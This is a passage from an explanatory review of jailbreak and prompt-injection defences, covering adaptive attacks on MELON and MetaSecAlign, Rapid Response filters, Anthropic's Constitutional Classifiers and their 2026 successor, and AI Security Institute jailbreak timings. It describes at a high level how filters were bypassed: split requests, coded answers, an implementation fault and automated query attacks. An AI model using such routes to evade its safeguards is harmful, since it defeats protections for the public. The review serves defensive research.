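| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | Prompt injection | 96 per cent |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Prompt injection | Above 90 per cent |
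| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Prompt injection | 71 per cent |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76 per cent, or 95 if the attacker knows the design |

The remaining two, StruQ and Data Sentinel, also failed. All of these attacks are bypasses in the sense used for processors. Fixed tests can be very misleading. Against MetaSecAlign, a standard collection of prompt injections succeeded 2 per cent of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A defence may also depend heavily on attackers not knowing how it works. MELON's designers assumed that an attacker would not know the harmless task it uses for the second run, and attackers who knew the design could get past most of the remaining protection.

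People were still better at this than automated search. In a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors collectively broke every one.

The experiments are much stronger evidence about whether the defences can fail than about how hard they are to beat. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave themselves ample computing power and did not try to measure that difficulty. When attacking the filters, they could also see the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. But the developers of most of these defences had claimed much more, and no defence they tested removed the weakness it was meant to fix.

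They are also careful about what a better test could establish. Even a strong adaptive attack that fails cannot prove a defence robust.

### Learning from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the assumption that attackers will keep finding jailbreaks. They note that people publicly broke the method behind Circuit Breakers within hours of its release. Instead of trying to build a defence that never fails, they measured how much a company could block after seeing one successful attack. Their best method works like this:

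1. The company finds one successful jailbreak of a given kind.
2. A language model writes 1,000 more attacks in the same style, covering different harmful subjects.
3. The company uses these attacks, along with harmless prompts, to train a filter that checks each prompt before the model answers.

The team tried this on six kinds of attack and three models, including GPT-4o. Given one example of each kind, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6 per cent. The team also tested altered versions to see whether the filter had learned more than the style of the examples. For instance, they switched an attack from one code to another and put more examples in many-shot attacks. The filter cut the success rate of these altered attacks by 93.6 per cent. If an attack had worked half the time, these reductions would lower its success rate to 0.2 and 3.2 per cent respectively.

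For comparison, the team had a language model write text patterns to block the attacks. These patterns also did well on the kind of attack they were written for, cutting its success rate more than 15-fold, but their performance dropped much more than the trained filter's on altered versions. A trained filter can evidently generalise better than fixed patterns.

The trained filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. The increase may be somewhat larger on other prompts, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection.

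Peng and colleagues thus offer evidence of limited generalisation. The altered attacks were variants of kinds that the filter had already seen, so the test doesn't measure protection against a new kind. The researchers also chose the alterations in advance rather than adjusting an attack until it got past the updated filter, which is how *The Attacker Moves Second* later defeated filters of a similar type. The method covers more than the single published attack, but it doesn't stop the model from answering a prompt that gets through.

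Rapid response also depends on noticing the first successful attack. The researchers assume that a company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if it could not recognise it in time to block it. By then the first attacker has the answer, so rapid response is better suited to harms that require many answers over time than to harms that need only one.

### Filters that start from written rules

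Most of the defences so far learn from what attackers have done. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from the information that attackers want to obtain. In that respect they resemble ConTExT, the processor design that protects data marked as secret whichever attack tries to reach it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic produces the training data:

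1. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes obtaining controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests on all these subjects, and answers to them.
3. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, using known jailbreaks among other methods. A language model also invents new attacks.
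4. Anthropic trains two filters on the results. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if it seems harmful.

The permitted list matters because a filter trained only on harmful chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new data without waiting for an attack.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions on a subject. Anthropic set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

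None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the graders required detail similar to an unprotected model's, no participant answered more than six, even with all their reports combined. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it exploited an implementation fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the second filter flagged an answer.

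The most successful of the remaining attacks reworded questions to look harmless or produced very long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. This conclusion suits the filter's developers, but a grader that counts expected phrases would be easy to exploit in this way.

Partial protection can matter a lot if an attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who has a 60 per cent chance of getting full details for each step of a complex process. If success on each step is independent, the chance of getting full details for all of ten steps is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because whatever works for the first will probably work for the rest.

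The prototype was impractical because it refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. An improved version, built to block information about chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. It stopped over 95 per cent of automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used disguises not found in its training data, while the model's own safety training stopped only 14 per cent. This is clear evidence that the filters generalise to unfamiliar attacks. But the 405 participants had not attacked this version, so their results don't show that a filter with so few refusals could withstand determined people.

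### What got through, and the 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk attacks found in further testing of a system with the original design. Each got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the usual detail. Four got it to answer all eight, and finding one of these took an average of 27 hours.

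Some attackers had split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others had persuaded the model to answer in coded language. The second filter received only the answer, and some coded answers look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the question. These attacks bypassed the design, since each filter worked as intended on the text it received. They also made the model less capable. Two similar disguises reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent in one case and 32.3 per cent in the other.

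Anthropic responded with a filter that reads the question and answer together. This supplies information that was missing before, but the filter may still miss some disguised attacks. The combined filter also needed more computing power, so the team added a lighter first check that sends only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. In the final version, the first check uses a simple calculation on the protected model's internal values and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second filter.

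| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks found | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038 per cent | 150 per cent |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036 per cent | 27.8 per cent |
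| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050 per cent | 3.5 per cent |

This filter had much lower overhead than its predecessor and refused less traffic, whereas better filters against processor attacks usually slowed programs more. The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours' work. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four such attacks on average, but there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

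The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Participants found eight high-risk attacks on them, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the test questions and the payments between trials.

The zeros in the table mean only that participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage filter, using automated tools and substantial effort. The filters generalise well enough to stop most attackers, and the final version may stop more. These results support the claim that filters make universal jailbreaks harder to find, but they don't show that the flaw class is fixed. The model behind the filters still has the information and can still answer.

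### Measuring the attacker's cost

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the effort an attack takes by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the experts have found one in every system they tested. But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

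In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the institute's Xander Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers had strengthened protection on particular subjects rather than making their models harder to jailbreak in general. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

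More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work. This helps explain why protection still varies between companies, as the British government acknowledges in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

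Seven hours is much longer than ten minutes, but still less than a working day for one expert. It would be enough to deter someone acting on impulse, and someone without the necessary skill might never succeed, but a well-funded group could easily pay an expert to do the work. If the expert publishes the jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort, at least until the company blocks it.

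Tests of newer models in 2026 gave similar results. The institute evaluated how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks and how well its safeguards prevented this. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks that required the model to act in several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version stopped the attack.

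Expert hours also don't account for attacks that need very little human work. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) describes an automated attack that defeated both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter. Its jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that were not used to find them. According to the paper, no earlier public work had reported a successful automated attack on Anthropic models with these classifiers, and earlier attacks on GPT-5 had required considerable human effort.

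| Target | Queries used to develop the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 |
| GPT-5's input filter | 800,000 | $210 |

The attack on Anthropic's classifiers used more than three times as many queries as all the participants in the trial of the final 2026 version. A trial that seems long in human hours can therefore be short compared with an automated attack. The attack's low price weakens a defence that relies on making attacks expensive, but the number of queries gives the company another chance to intervene. A filter that judges each conversation separately can't detect that somebody is sending hundreds of thousands of related requests, whereas a company that monitors whole accounts might notice and stop them before the attack succeeds.
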